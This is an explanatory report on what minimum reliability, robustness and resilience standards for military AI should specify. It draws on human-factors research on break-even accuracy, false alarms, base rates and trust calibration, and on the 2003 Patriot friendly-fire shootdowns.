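# Minimum reliability, robustness and resilience standards for military AI that support operator trust

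## What would a minimum standard for military AI have to specify?

Military artificial intelligence includes missile-defence batteries that classify incoming objects, drones that fly beside crewed jets, programs that search surveillance imagery, and language models that help staff officers draft plans. Most of these systems work with an operator who sets their tasks, reads their output or supervises them. The operator has to judge how far to rely on the system, usually without time to check its work in full. A minimum standard sets out what a system must achieve, and what evidence its developers must produce, before armed forces field it for a given use.

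In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked what minimum levels of reliability, robustness and resilience people need from an AI system before they can trust it as a partner, and how those levels vary with the operator, the mission, the environment and the division of tasks and authority between person and machine. They proposed these questions for future research and did not answer them. Few US military programmes were studying trust directly at the time. Of 287 AI research components in the 2020 defence budget, 11 mentioned the word "trust", although others used related terms such as "assurance".

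Operators who trust a good system too little leave it unused and lose the speed or precision it offers, while those who trust a system too much follow it when it is wrong. On 2 April 2003, in central Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence system misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. Because the system was in automatic engagement mode, that order was enough for it to fire a few seconds later, killing the pilot. Konaev and colleagues recount that investigators partly blamed the operators' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation".

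The question has become more pressing since 2021, when the CSET researchers judged machine-learning systems largely unready for operational use, apart from some information processing. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, set out to give three million personnel access to leading AI models. It listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and judged the risks of moving too slowly greater than those of "imperfect alignment". Under that kind of pressure, a vague standard offers no protection, because testers cannot show that a system has failed it.

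### Reliability, robustness and resilience

Suppose an operator is searching for vehicles in video from a small reconnaissance drone. An AI aid draws a box around anything it classifies as a vehicle, and the operator looks at the boxes and reports to a commander. The aid finds nearly every vehicle in clear weather but fewer than half in blowing dust, and nothing on the screen shows the operator that its performance has dropped.

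Reliability is the probability that a system performs its specified function, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. For the aid, that might be the chance that it handles every frame correctly during a two-hour flight in clear daylight. This probability can fall sharply as the number of uses grows. If an aid is right on 95% of frames and its errors are independent, it gets through 50 frames without a mistake only about 8% of the time.

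Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when inputs or conditions differ from those it was built and tested for, including under attack. These differences can include dust, camouflage nets, and patterns painted to defeat the software. A robust system can still be mediocre, because robustness measures only how much performance changes across conditions. An aid that finds 70% of vehicles in clear air and 68% in dust is robust. One that finds 95% in clear air but 40% in dust is not, although it is the better aid in clear air.

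Resilience is the ability of a system, or of a human-machine team, to detect a failure, limit its effects and recover. The drone aid has almost none, since a screen without boxes looks the same whether the road is empty or the picture is too poor to search. A simple check on image contrast could remove the boxes and display a warning when the picture degrades. The aid would find no more vehicles in dust, but the warning would prompt the operator to go back to watching the raw video, so the team would recover from a failure that the software cannot fix.

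A formula for availability, the share of time a system is usable, also separates reliability from resilience. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) gives it as

availability = mean time to failure / (mean time to failure + mean time to recovery).

A system that runs for 99 hours between failures and takes one hour to restore has an availability of 99%. So does a system that runs for 9.9 hours between failures and takes six minutes to restore. A crew on a two-hour flight might prefer the first system because it fails less often, while a headquarters that works round the clock might prefer the second because its outages are shorter. The availability figure alone would not help either of them choose.

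Official definitions distinguish reliability, robustness and resilience in different ways. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets AI policy for US national security agencies, defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". This is close to the wording of ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international technical specification, but omits its phrase "for a given time interval". The memorandum's definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions. The memorandum does not define resilience, although its definition of "AI incident response" covers detection and recovery.

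The older US principle, "reliable", adopted by the Department of Defense in 2020, is broader. It requires AI to have well-defined uses and to be tested for "safety, security, and effectiveness" within them. Emelia Probasco, in CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* (2022), objects that engineers have to verify those qualities separately, and that the principle leaves out consistency over time. Her example is software that recognises mobile missile carriers correctly 99.99% of the time and then drifts to 98%. Errors would rise from 1 to 200 per 10,000 images, and an error might mean mistaking a missile carrier for a passenger bus.

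Britain treats robustness and security as parts of reliability. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires systems to perform "within acceptable performance parameters" but gives no number. A training card that accompanies the British principles, *What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development*, explains robustness as a system's "resilience when operating beyond its expected conditions", which leaves no separate word for recovery. The European Defence Agency lists reliability, robustness and resilience, and measures resilience by the mean time to recovery. But its measures of reliability include performance on unfamiliar and deliberately altered data, which is robustness. It also defines robustness as holding performance under "any circumstances", which no finite test could establish. Because of these differences, two contractors could each deliver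 a "reliable" drone aid even if one had tested it only in clear weather and the other had also tested it in dust.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Trust is an attitude, which Konaev and colleagues define as a person's confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish its tasks. They also cite a widely used definition from a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, under which trust arises only where a person is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is what the operator does with the output. Trust and reliance often go together, but an operator who doubts the drone aid may still report its boxes because there is no time to look again. Another may trust it completely but hold back because standing orders require a second source.

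Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. If an aid performs worse in a dust storm than on a clear morning, an operator who trusts it equally in both is miscalibrated in at least one. More trust is therefore not a sensible goal in itself. Experiments are needed to determine whether better reliability brings trust into line with performance.

A standard also has to distinguish trust from performance and from the evidence of performance. Suppose the aid finds 90% of vehicles in clear weather, testers have tried it on 20 images, and the operator believes that it misses nothing. More testing would strengthen the evidence without changing the aid. A better model would find more vehicles, but the operator would still be wrong about the ones it missed. A week of training might correct the operator's belief, but it wouldn't change the aid or the test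 record.

The aid can raise a false alarm by reporting something that is not there, such as by drawing a box around a boulder, or it can miss something that is there, such as a truck under trees. An operator who relies on the aid too heavily may then report the boulder as a vehicle, which researchers call an error of commission, or overlook the truck because no box marks it, which they call an error of omission. Engineers can usually reduce one kind of mistake by changing how certain the software must be before it draws a box, but this increases the other kind.

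This affects whose performance a standard should cover. A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more AI-enabled systems that share a task. In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, an expert committee judged that such a team will outperform people or AI alone only if the people can predict the system's behaviour, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output and control it in time. Testing the software alone cannot show whether these conditions are met.

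### Why "95% accurate" is not a standard

A supplier's claim that the drone aid is "95% accurate" may reveal little about how well it finds vehicles. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of all answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 video frames contain a vehicle. An aid that never draws a box is right about the 950 empty frames, so it scores 95% despite being useless. An aid that boxes all 50 vehicles, but also puts a box in 50 empty frames, scores 95% too and may be very useful. For this reason, the European Defence Agency warns against accuracy when one class of object is much rarer than another, as targets generally are.

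The accuracy figure also doesn't show how the aid's output changes with the setting. Suppose the second aid is flown over quieter country, where only 5 frames in 1,000 contain a vehicle. If it errs on empty frames at the same rate as before, it puts boxes in about 52 empty frames. Its accuracy is still about 95%, but the share of boxes that contain a vehicle has fallen from one in two to one in eleven. A usable standard therefore has to specify what the aid must do and for whom, and then name a measure that fits that function. For a search task, the miss rate and the number of false alarms per hour are more informative than accuracy.

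The threshold is the lowest performance at which armed forces may field the system for that use. A sensible starting point is the rule in *Measuring Reliability*, another of the British training cards, that a system replacing people or an established method must perform at least as reliably as they did. Testers must then measure the people as well, on the same video. The rule gives little guidance for an aid that works beside an operator without replacing anyone, and it does not settle how to weigh misses against false alarms when the aid does better on one and worse on the other.

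A threshold means little without an operating envelope, which engineers also call the operational design domain: the conditions in which the system is specified and tested to work. For the drone aid, the envelope would cover light, visibility, altitude, terrain and vehicle types. If it also includes dust, the aid has to meet the threshold in dusty conditions; otherwise, the operator needs a way to tell that dust has taken the aid outside its envelope.

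The confidence level is how often a test procedure would keep a system that falls short of the threshold from passing. An aid that gets 19 of 20 test images right scores 95%, but an aid whose true rate is 85% would do at least that well in about 18% of such tests, so the result is weak evidence. Test results also apply only to the version tested. The Department of War wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test each new one.

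The standard has to specify how the system behaves when it fails, because any threshold short of perfection allows some failures. It should state how the system detects a fault, what the operator sees, what the system stops doing and how quickly normal operation has to resume.

The standard must also name who may accept a shortfall. The UK Ministry of Defence expects a designated "duty holder" to refuse a system unless satisfied that they can control it in proportion to its risks. The US Department of War has set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. Exceptions can be reasonable, since a unit under attack may be better off with a partly tested aid than with none, but if the standard doesn't name who can approve them, the decision falls to whoever most urgently wants the system.

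The table sets the supplier's claim beside a specification that fills in all seven parts. Its figures are invented for illustration.

| Part of the standard | What "95% accurate" specifies | A fuller specification for the drone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Nothing | Box every motor vehicle in view, for an operator who checks each box before reporting |
| Measure | A share of correct answers, with misses and false alarms mixed together | Share of vehicles missed; false boxes per hour of video |
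| Threshold | 95% | At most 10% missed; at most six false boxes per hour |
| Operating envelope | Nothing | Daylight, visibility above 5 km, altitude of 100 to 400 m, desert or farmland |
| Confidence level | Nothing | 90%: the test would pass an aid that falls short no more than one time in ten |
| Behaviour on failure | Nothing | Within two seconds of leaving the envelope, remove the boxes and show a warning; the operator searches the raw video |
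| Who may accept a shortfall | Nothing | A named commander, in writing, for one operation |

The conditions in the second half of the CSET question affect different rows. The mission mainly affects the threshold, because missing a truck is more serious on a convoy route than in a training exercise. The environment determines the envelope. The operator's skill and workload, and the authority given to the machine, affect the function itself. If the aid passed its boxes straight to a weapon, nobody would check them, and the weapon could act on any of the six false boxes an hour.

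## How accurate must an AI aid be before it improves its operator's decisions?

An inaccurate aid can leave its operator worse off than having no aid, because the operator wastes time on false alerts or stops looking for things the aid has missed. There should be a break-even level of accuracy at which the operator does equally well with or without the aid. If that level were the same for every task, a standard could use it as the minimum.

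### The 0.70 estimate

The best-known estimate comes from *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), by the human-factors researchers Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. They pooled experiments on diagnostic aids, which tell an operator whether something such as a fault or a target is present. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes their method. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 studies. In each study, participants could see all the raw data the aid used and knew the aid could be wrong. A comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid than without it, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not significant. A few comparisons from studies that tested several versions of an aid scored 2 or −2.

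Wickens and Dixon plotted these scores against the share of the aid's answers that were correct and fitted a straight line. The line crossed zero at 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.77. Researchers in this field call the share of correct answers "reliability", but it is accuracy, with all the weaknesses of that measure.

Wickens and Dixon also found that the aid's accuracy affected performance more when workload was high. A busy operator has little attention to spare for checking the aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) still cites 70–75% as the critical range, and notes that people often choose to rely on a flawed aid to save effort for other tasks. A poor aid may therefore do the most harm to busy operators, who most need help.

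The estimate is shakier than its confidence interval suggests. A score based on statistical significance depends partly on how many people took part, so Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is relative to the spread of the data. They also dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison with unaided work and added three others, which left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line was

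effect size = 7.11 × accuracy − 4.64,

which crosses zero at 0.65. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72, and accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in benefit. Just two of the 12 studies had found that an aid did any harm. Both came from the same research group and used similar simulated flying tasks, and without them there would have been no break-even point to calculate.

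Aids of similar accuracy had very different effects depending on the task. When an aid was right about two-thirds of the time, it greatly improved people's performance in an artificial visual search (an effect size of about 3), made almost no difference to certified air traffic controllers (0.07), and worsened the performance of people operating a simulated drone (as low as −0.78). In the one experiment on combat identification, students clearly benefited from an aid that was 88% accurate, while the benefit at 75% was smaller and statistically uncertain.

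Some of this variation probably reflects how well people perform without help. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, a diagnostic aid clearly improved detection by novices but made no measurable difference to certified screeners, who were much better without it. Many of the pooled experiments used students or other novices, so the break-even point they produced may be too low for trained military operators. All the studies that Rein and colleagues analysed date from 2010 or earlier, before the machine-learning systems that armed forces now field. Konaev and colleagues add that most research on trust between people and machines takes place under closely controlled laboratory conditions, and that nobody knows how well the findings apply to operations.

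### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

A break-even figure for accuracy treats false alarms and misses as equally bad, but operators react to them differently. After many false alarms, people respond to alerts slowly or ignore them (the "cry-wolf effect"). After many misses, they stop trusting the aid's silence and watch the raw data themselves, which takes attention away from their other work. Researchers call acting on an alert "compliance" and leaving the raw data alone while the aid is silent "reliance", a much narrower sense of the word than usual.

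Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, directly compared the two kinds of error. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for failures, which occurred in half of the 80 trials. Some students worked unaided, some had a perfect voice alert, and the others had an aid that was right on 60% of trials and were told which kind of error to expect. The table gives the results for the gauge. Sensitivity measures how well people told failures from normal readings, with zero meaning guesswork.

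| Aid | Aid's errors in 80 trials | Sensitivity (d′) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | None | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |

Students with the miss-prone aid did not differ significantly from those with no aid, because they kept checking the gauge and caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed. When the aid sounded, they responded as quickly as the students with the perfect aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to respond to a true alert, apparently because they checked the gauge first, and they still accepted 35% of the false alerts. They also did worse at the joystick task than the perfect-aid group while their aid was silent, even though it never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues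 suggest that false alarms lower people's opinion of the whole aid because they are so noticeable and often so annoying.

An aid that errs toward false alarms can sometimes serve its operator better than one that errs toward misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) asked student pilots to do a task resembling flight control while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. With a simple two-state alert, the aid was right in 75% of cases in both experiments. In the first it made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 encounters, and in the second it made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots complied less with the second aid, yet they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the flight task. They could probably ignore the display while it was silent because it missed so few conflicts.

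These results may be compatible. The false-alarm-prone aid in the gauge experiment sounded on 80% of failure-free trials, while the one in the cockpit experiment sounded in about half of the harmless encounters. Accepting some extra false alarms may free the operator's attention, until there are so many that an alert means very little. Neither experiment tested enough settings to find that point.

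The doctoral dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled data from 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once. Two measures predicted how often people relied on the aid without checking: positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, and negative predictive value, the share of silences that are right. A 10-percentage-point rise in positive predictive value went with a rise of about 7 points in the share of alerts people acted on without checking. A 10-point rise in negative predictive value went with a rise of about 9 points in the share of silences they accepted without checking. A specification that gives only overall accuracy does not include either measure.

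### Why most alerts can be wrong

As with the drone aid over quiet country, the share of alerts that are right depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common real targets are. Suppose an air-defence aid examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are hostile. It has a 95% hit rate, so it gives an alert for 95 of the hostile objects and misses 5. It has a 5% false-alarm rate, so it also gives an alert for 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Of its 590 alerts, 95 are right, or about 16%. Its silences are right 9,405 times out of 9,410. In general,

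share of alerts that are right = h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b)),

where h is the hit rate, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate.

If half of the objects were hostile, 95% of the same aid's alerts would be right. Laboratory experiments are often closer to that case. In both the gauge and the cockpit experiments, about half of the events were real. Hostile objects are usually far rarer in operations, so an aid that operators trusted in a trial may produce mostly false alerts in the field, even with the same software. An operator who learns that five in six alerts are wrong has good reason to hesitate over the next one, even though it could be a real missile.

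Even if the aid caught every hostile object, the share of alerts that were right would rise only from 16% to 17%. Developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to just under 1% for half of the alerts to be right, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten to be right.

Rein and colleagues examined a real system with this problem, software that warns US air traffic controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. Engineers had tested 30 experimental versions on recorded traffic from the Washington area, shifting flight times to create enough conflicts. The best results were a hit rate of 91% and a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, yet at most about 20% of the alerts were right. The software's accuracy was 96% if analysts counted every pair of aircraft that it had correctly ignored, and 19% if they counted none. All estimates of the break-even point fall well inside that range.

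Neither way of counting is obviously correct. The engineers had included pairs of aircraft up to 25 nautical miles apart, many of which controllers would have dismissed at a glance. Anyone testing an aid for drone video or air defence faces the same choice, because a test can include any number of empty frames or harmless objects for the aid to correctly ignore. A developer could raise the accuracy figure by adding easy cases. Correctly ignoring these cases does not raise the share of alerts that are right, because that share is calculated only from the alerts the aid gives. However, it also depends on how many real targets the test contains.

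Operators cannot easily work out how likely an alert is to be real from a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Schuler describes an experiment in which 48 physicians had to calculate how likely a positive medical test was to be right. They succeeded in only 10% of cases when given probabilities, but in 46% when given the same information as counts of patients. An operator's manual would do better to state a base rate and the resulting count, such as "about 95 of every 590 alerts will be real", than to give the two percentages.

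### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

An operator with an AI aid can make better decisions than the operator alone but worse decisions than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23).

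People working with an AI did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). One set of experiments, which used the same design for each task, shows both effects. In classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

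In most of the experiments, people chose from a fixed set of options, as an operator does when classifying a radar track. On these tasks, people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone (g = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, showed a small gain that was not statistically significant. Explanations and confidence scores, which developers often add to help operators judge an AI's output, made no significant difference on average.

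Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and read the studies, and drew 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, so some entries may be wrong. Even so, the results followed the same pattern as the first analysis, though the studies were largely different and the AI much newer.

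People probably lose some of the benefit of an accurate aid by overruling it too often. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises earlier research as showing that people rely more on better aids, but that the gap between how much they rely on an aid and how much its accuracy would justify grows as aids improve. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had an aid with a sensitivity of 3, enough to be right about 93% of the time if it favours neither misses nor false alarms. They combined its advice with their own judgement much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs. Other operators become complacent and rely too much on an aid that is nearly always right.

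Armed forces may have reason to keep an operator even where the AI scores higher. These experiments measured performance on a set task, and an operator may be there for other reasons, such as legal responsibility or the ability to notice that the situation has changed. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to compare the combination with the unaided person where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. But a commander who adds an operator to a more accurate system should not assume that the operator will catch its errors without introducing others. Dividing the task between the person and the AI may help. Combinations that did so performed better in the 2026 analysis, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation.

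### Using a break-even figure in a fielding threshold

An accuracy of 0.70 would be far too weak as a general threshold. With the same 10,000 objects, 100 of them hostile, an aid that catches 70% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 30% of the rest is 70% accurate. It would produce 3,040 alerts, of which 70, or about one in 43, would be right. An accuracy of 0.70 is also only the break-even point, where an aid gives no benefit on average, so a force that fielded one at exactly that level would pay for the aid and the training without improving performance.

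The estimate has some value as a warning. If an aid is right less than about three-quarters of the time in a test where real targets and empty cases are about equally common, its developer should have to show that operators do better with it than without it. Armed forces cannot rely on operators to notice that an aid isn't helping and switch it off because, as Wickens and Colcombe note, people may keep depending on an aid even when they would perform better by ignoring it.

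A better use of the research is to copy its method and measure the break-even point for the specific task. Testers would give trained operators comparable sets of cases with and without the aid, under a realistic workload, and would also test the aid alone. They would record misses, false alarms and response times separately, along with performance on the operator's other duties, which a poor aid may harm first. The trial might show that operators using the drone aid miss 10% of vehicles, compared with 20% for unaided operators, but mistake twice as many boulders for vehicles. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each kind of error harms the mission, so it can't be decided from a break-even figure alone.

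The trial should also use a realistic base rate, or at least include long stretches in which nothing hostile appears. This makes testing slow, because if one object in 100 is hostile, an operator has to work through about 2,000 objects to see 20 hostile ones. Testers can save time by adding hostile objects, but they have to recalculate the share of alerts that would be right in the field, and they will not see how operators behave when most alerts are false.

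## Does higher reliability lead operators to trust a system the right amount?

Operators generally trust a more reliable system more, but their trust does not rise in proportion to its reliability. Some come to believe a system is flawless because they have never seen it fail, while others reject a good system after a single mistake. Their trust also depends heavily on what they can see of the system's errors and on what other tasks they have at the time.

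### What it means for trust to match performance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argue that people's beliefs about a system produce an attitude of trust, which leads them to form an intention to rely on the system and then to rely on it. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it but still not rely on it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, whatever the level of trust.

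Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what a system can do. In their example, the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. Distrust is trust that falls short of what a system can do, and it led some paper-mill operators to reject automated controllers.

Operators can trust a system about the right amount on average but far too much or too little in particular situations. Suppose the drone aid's operator believes it finds 70% of vehicles in clear air and 65% in dust, but it actually finds 95% and 40%. In Lee and See's terms, this trust has poor resolution, because a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Trust can also lack specificity. An operator might trust boxes around motorcycles as much as boxes around trucks, although the aid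 is much worse at motorcycles. Or they might lower their trust only after a week of poor results instead of when the dust arrives.

### Three ways to measure trust

Konaev and colleagues describe how researchers estimate trust from surveys, behaviour or physiological signs. In surveys, people rate how far they trust a system, usually on a numerical scale. Behavioural measures record how people use its output, such as how often they follow its advice. Physiological measures include electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity in the brain and can track changes in anxiety or vigilance, and software that sorts facial expressions into positive and negative emotions. All of these measures are indirect, and Konaev and colleagues quote a review that found "an urgent need" to deal with the differences between the measures used in AI research.

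The measures often diverge because they capture different things. A survey records an attitude, which can differ from behaviour for all the reasons in Lee and See's chain. A question at the end of a session also misses changes in trust during it. Physiological signs can track those changes as they happen, but they may reflect an air-defence operator's anxiety about an approaching missile rather than doubt about the software.

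People whom a survey rates as complacent can even be better at catching a system's failures. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment that used a questionnaire about complacency, here meaning a general readiness to trust automation. When an aid's reliability was constant, participants with high scores caught 53.4% of its failures, while those with low scores caught 18.7%. A commander who used the questionnaire to screen out careless monitors would have removed the better ones. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

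Behaviour is closer to what a commander cares about, but the overall rate of reliance can mislead too. Suppose the drone aid draws 100 boxes, of which 80 contain a vehicle, and two operators each accept 80 boxes. The first accepts 76 correct boxes and 4 false ones, while the second accepts 64 correct boxes and 16 false ones. Both rely on the aid as often as it is right, but the second operator mistakes 16 boulders for vehicles and discards 16 real vehicles, compared with 4 of each for the first. To tell the two apart, testers must count correct and false boxes separately, so they need to know whether each box contains a vehicle.

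### How errors lower trust

The US Army has studied this with the Autonomous Squad Member, a small ground robot that accompanies an infantry squad. In the project's first experiments, researchers developed an icon display that showed the robot's goals, reasoning and expected results at a glance. They then asked whether such a display would protect trust when the robot made mistakes, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019).

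Participants watched simulated teams of soldiers and a robot move through a training course, and rated the robot. The soldiers always responded correctly to events along the route, but the robot occasionally misread one and responded wrongly. It always showed what it was doing, why, and what it expected to happen. In some trials it also showed the underlying logic of its decisions.

Participants who saw the robot make an error trusted it less than those who never saw one, and kept rating it as less reliable after it stopped making errors. Their ratings slowly recovered, but their confidence in those ratings stayed lower for the rest of the trials. This happened whether or not the robot showed its logic. Showing the logic did raise trust when the robot was collecting or filtering information, and Julia Wright, who led the study, thinks it may offset some effects of unreliability on particular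 tasks.

These results support the view that reliability raises trust, but they do not show that participants' trust was miscalibrated. Seeing a robot fail gives people real evidence about it, so their lower rating afterwards may well be more accurate than the earlier one. Participants also watched the robot without depending on it, so the experiment measured their attitude, not their reliance. A display that restored trust would not necessarily improve calibration, and would worsen it if people became more confident in a robot that was still misreading events.

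Reliability also affects some people's trust more than others'. According to Lee and See, several studies found that some participants changed their trust substantially as an automated system became more or less capable, while others hardly changed it.

### Why operators stop checking

In most research on automation, complacency means monitoring a system too little because it seems to be working. It contributes to automation bias, which is unwarranted reliance on a system's output.

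*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes the classic experiment. Forty people used a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

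After about 20 minutes, participants using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those using one whose reliability changed. When participants had no other task, this difference disappeared and they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

This experiment compared constant with changing reliability, and the constant group included people whose routine had low reliability, yet it is often cited as evidence that high reliability breeds complacency. Predictable performance seems to have weakened the constant group's monitoring. The result still matters for highly reliable systems, because a system that almost never fails gives its operator a long, steady run of correct answers. A military shift also lasts far longer than 20 minutes, and operators usually have other duties.

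A related problem appears when a machine takes over more of a task. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments compared systems ranging from those that only filter information, through those that interpret it and recommend an action, to those that carry the action out. The researchers ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated these ranks with people's performance. More automation went with better performance while the system worked (an average correlation of 0.51 across 16 experiments, on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34 across nine). People also tended to know less about what was happening around them with more automation (−0.29 across 11).

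The trade-off looked steepest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this shift, the correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown, though the second figure appears to rest on only two experiments. Participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the studies in the meta-analysis were chosen reasonably, but doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces, where systems behave in ways that simple ones do not.

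The meta-analysis compared systems by how much the machine did, not how often it was right, so it is only indirect evidence about reliability. But the two tend to rise together, because armed forces are more likely to hand over a task once a machine does it well. The operator then gets less practice at the task and has less reason to follow it closely, which leaves them less ready for the rare failure.

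Experience does not reliably protect operators against automation bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interface design can contribute to it even among highly trained users such as pilots.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft less than two weeks apart. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names the two men killed as Kevin Main and David Williams.

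As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

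The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. Engineers had programmed the Patriot computer with criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, but the board thought the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

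The board found that the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. In either case, the crew had little chance to find independent evidence.

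The second shootdown, on 2 April, was of the US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Having more people in the chain did not prevent the error, and if they all relied on the same kind of automated classification, their agreement was little extra evidence that the identification was correct.

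The Army had known that Patriot could make such mistakes. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown the system misclassifying objects in the air. Developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and the crews' training and procedures did not reflect the test results. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the weakness, but never tested whether they could.

Instead, crews learned that the system was dependable. Hawley writes that, after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, its culture stressed "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The British board also found that the US Army trained crews to trust the system and had not focused their training on spotting false alarms. The Army's own board criticised "rote drills" and judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

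The crews' trust was therefore too high for the system but consistent with what the Army had taught them. Hawley warns against blaming operators too much for problems that began years earlier with developers, trainers and commanders. *Machine Failing* (2024) makes a similar argument. The Patriot shootdowns are one of four cases it cites in support of its theory of how flaws in software development and acquisition contribute to military accidents. In later remarks reported by Breaking Defense, Hawley described an automated system with an inadequately trained crew as "de facto fully automated".

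Patriot's record in the campaign also shows why a single reliability figure is a poor guide to trust. US units made 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The launches were right 82% of the time, above the 0.70 break-even estimate, yet the Army considered the rate of friendly fire unacceptable. The figure counts only launches, so it does not show how often the system misclassified the aircraft it tracked. It also depends on what was in the sky. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that US and allied forces quickly won control of the air, which sharply changed the mix of objects a battery would encounter. Automating the defences would have made more sense under heavy missile attack. As the base rate of missiles fell, crews should have trusted each alert less.

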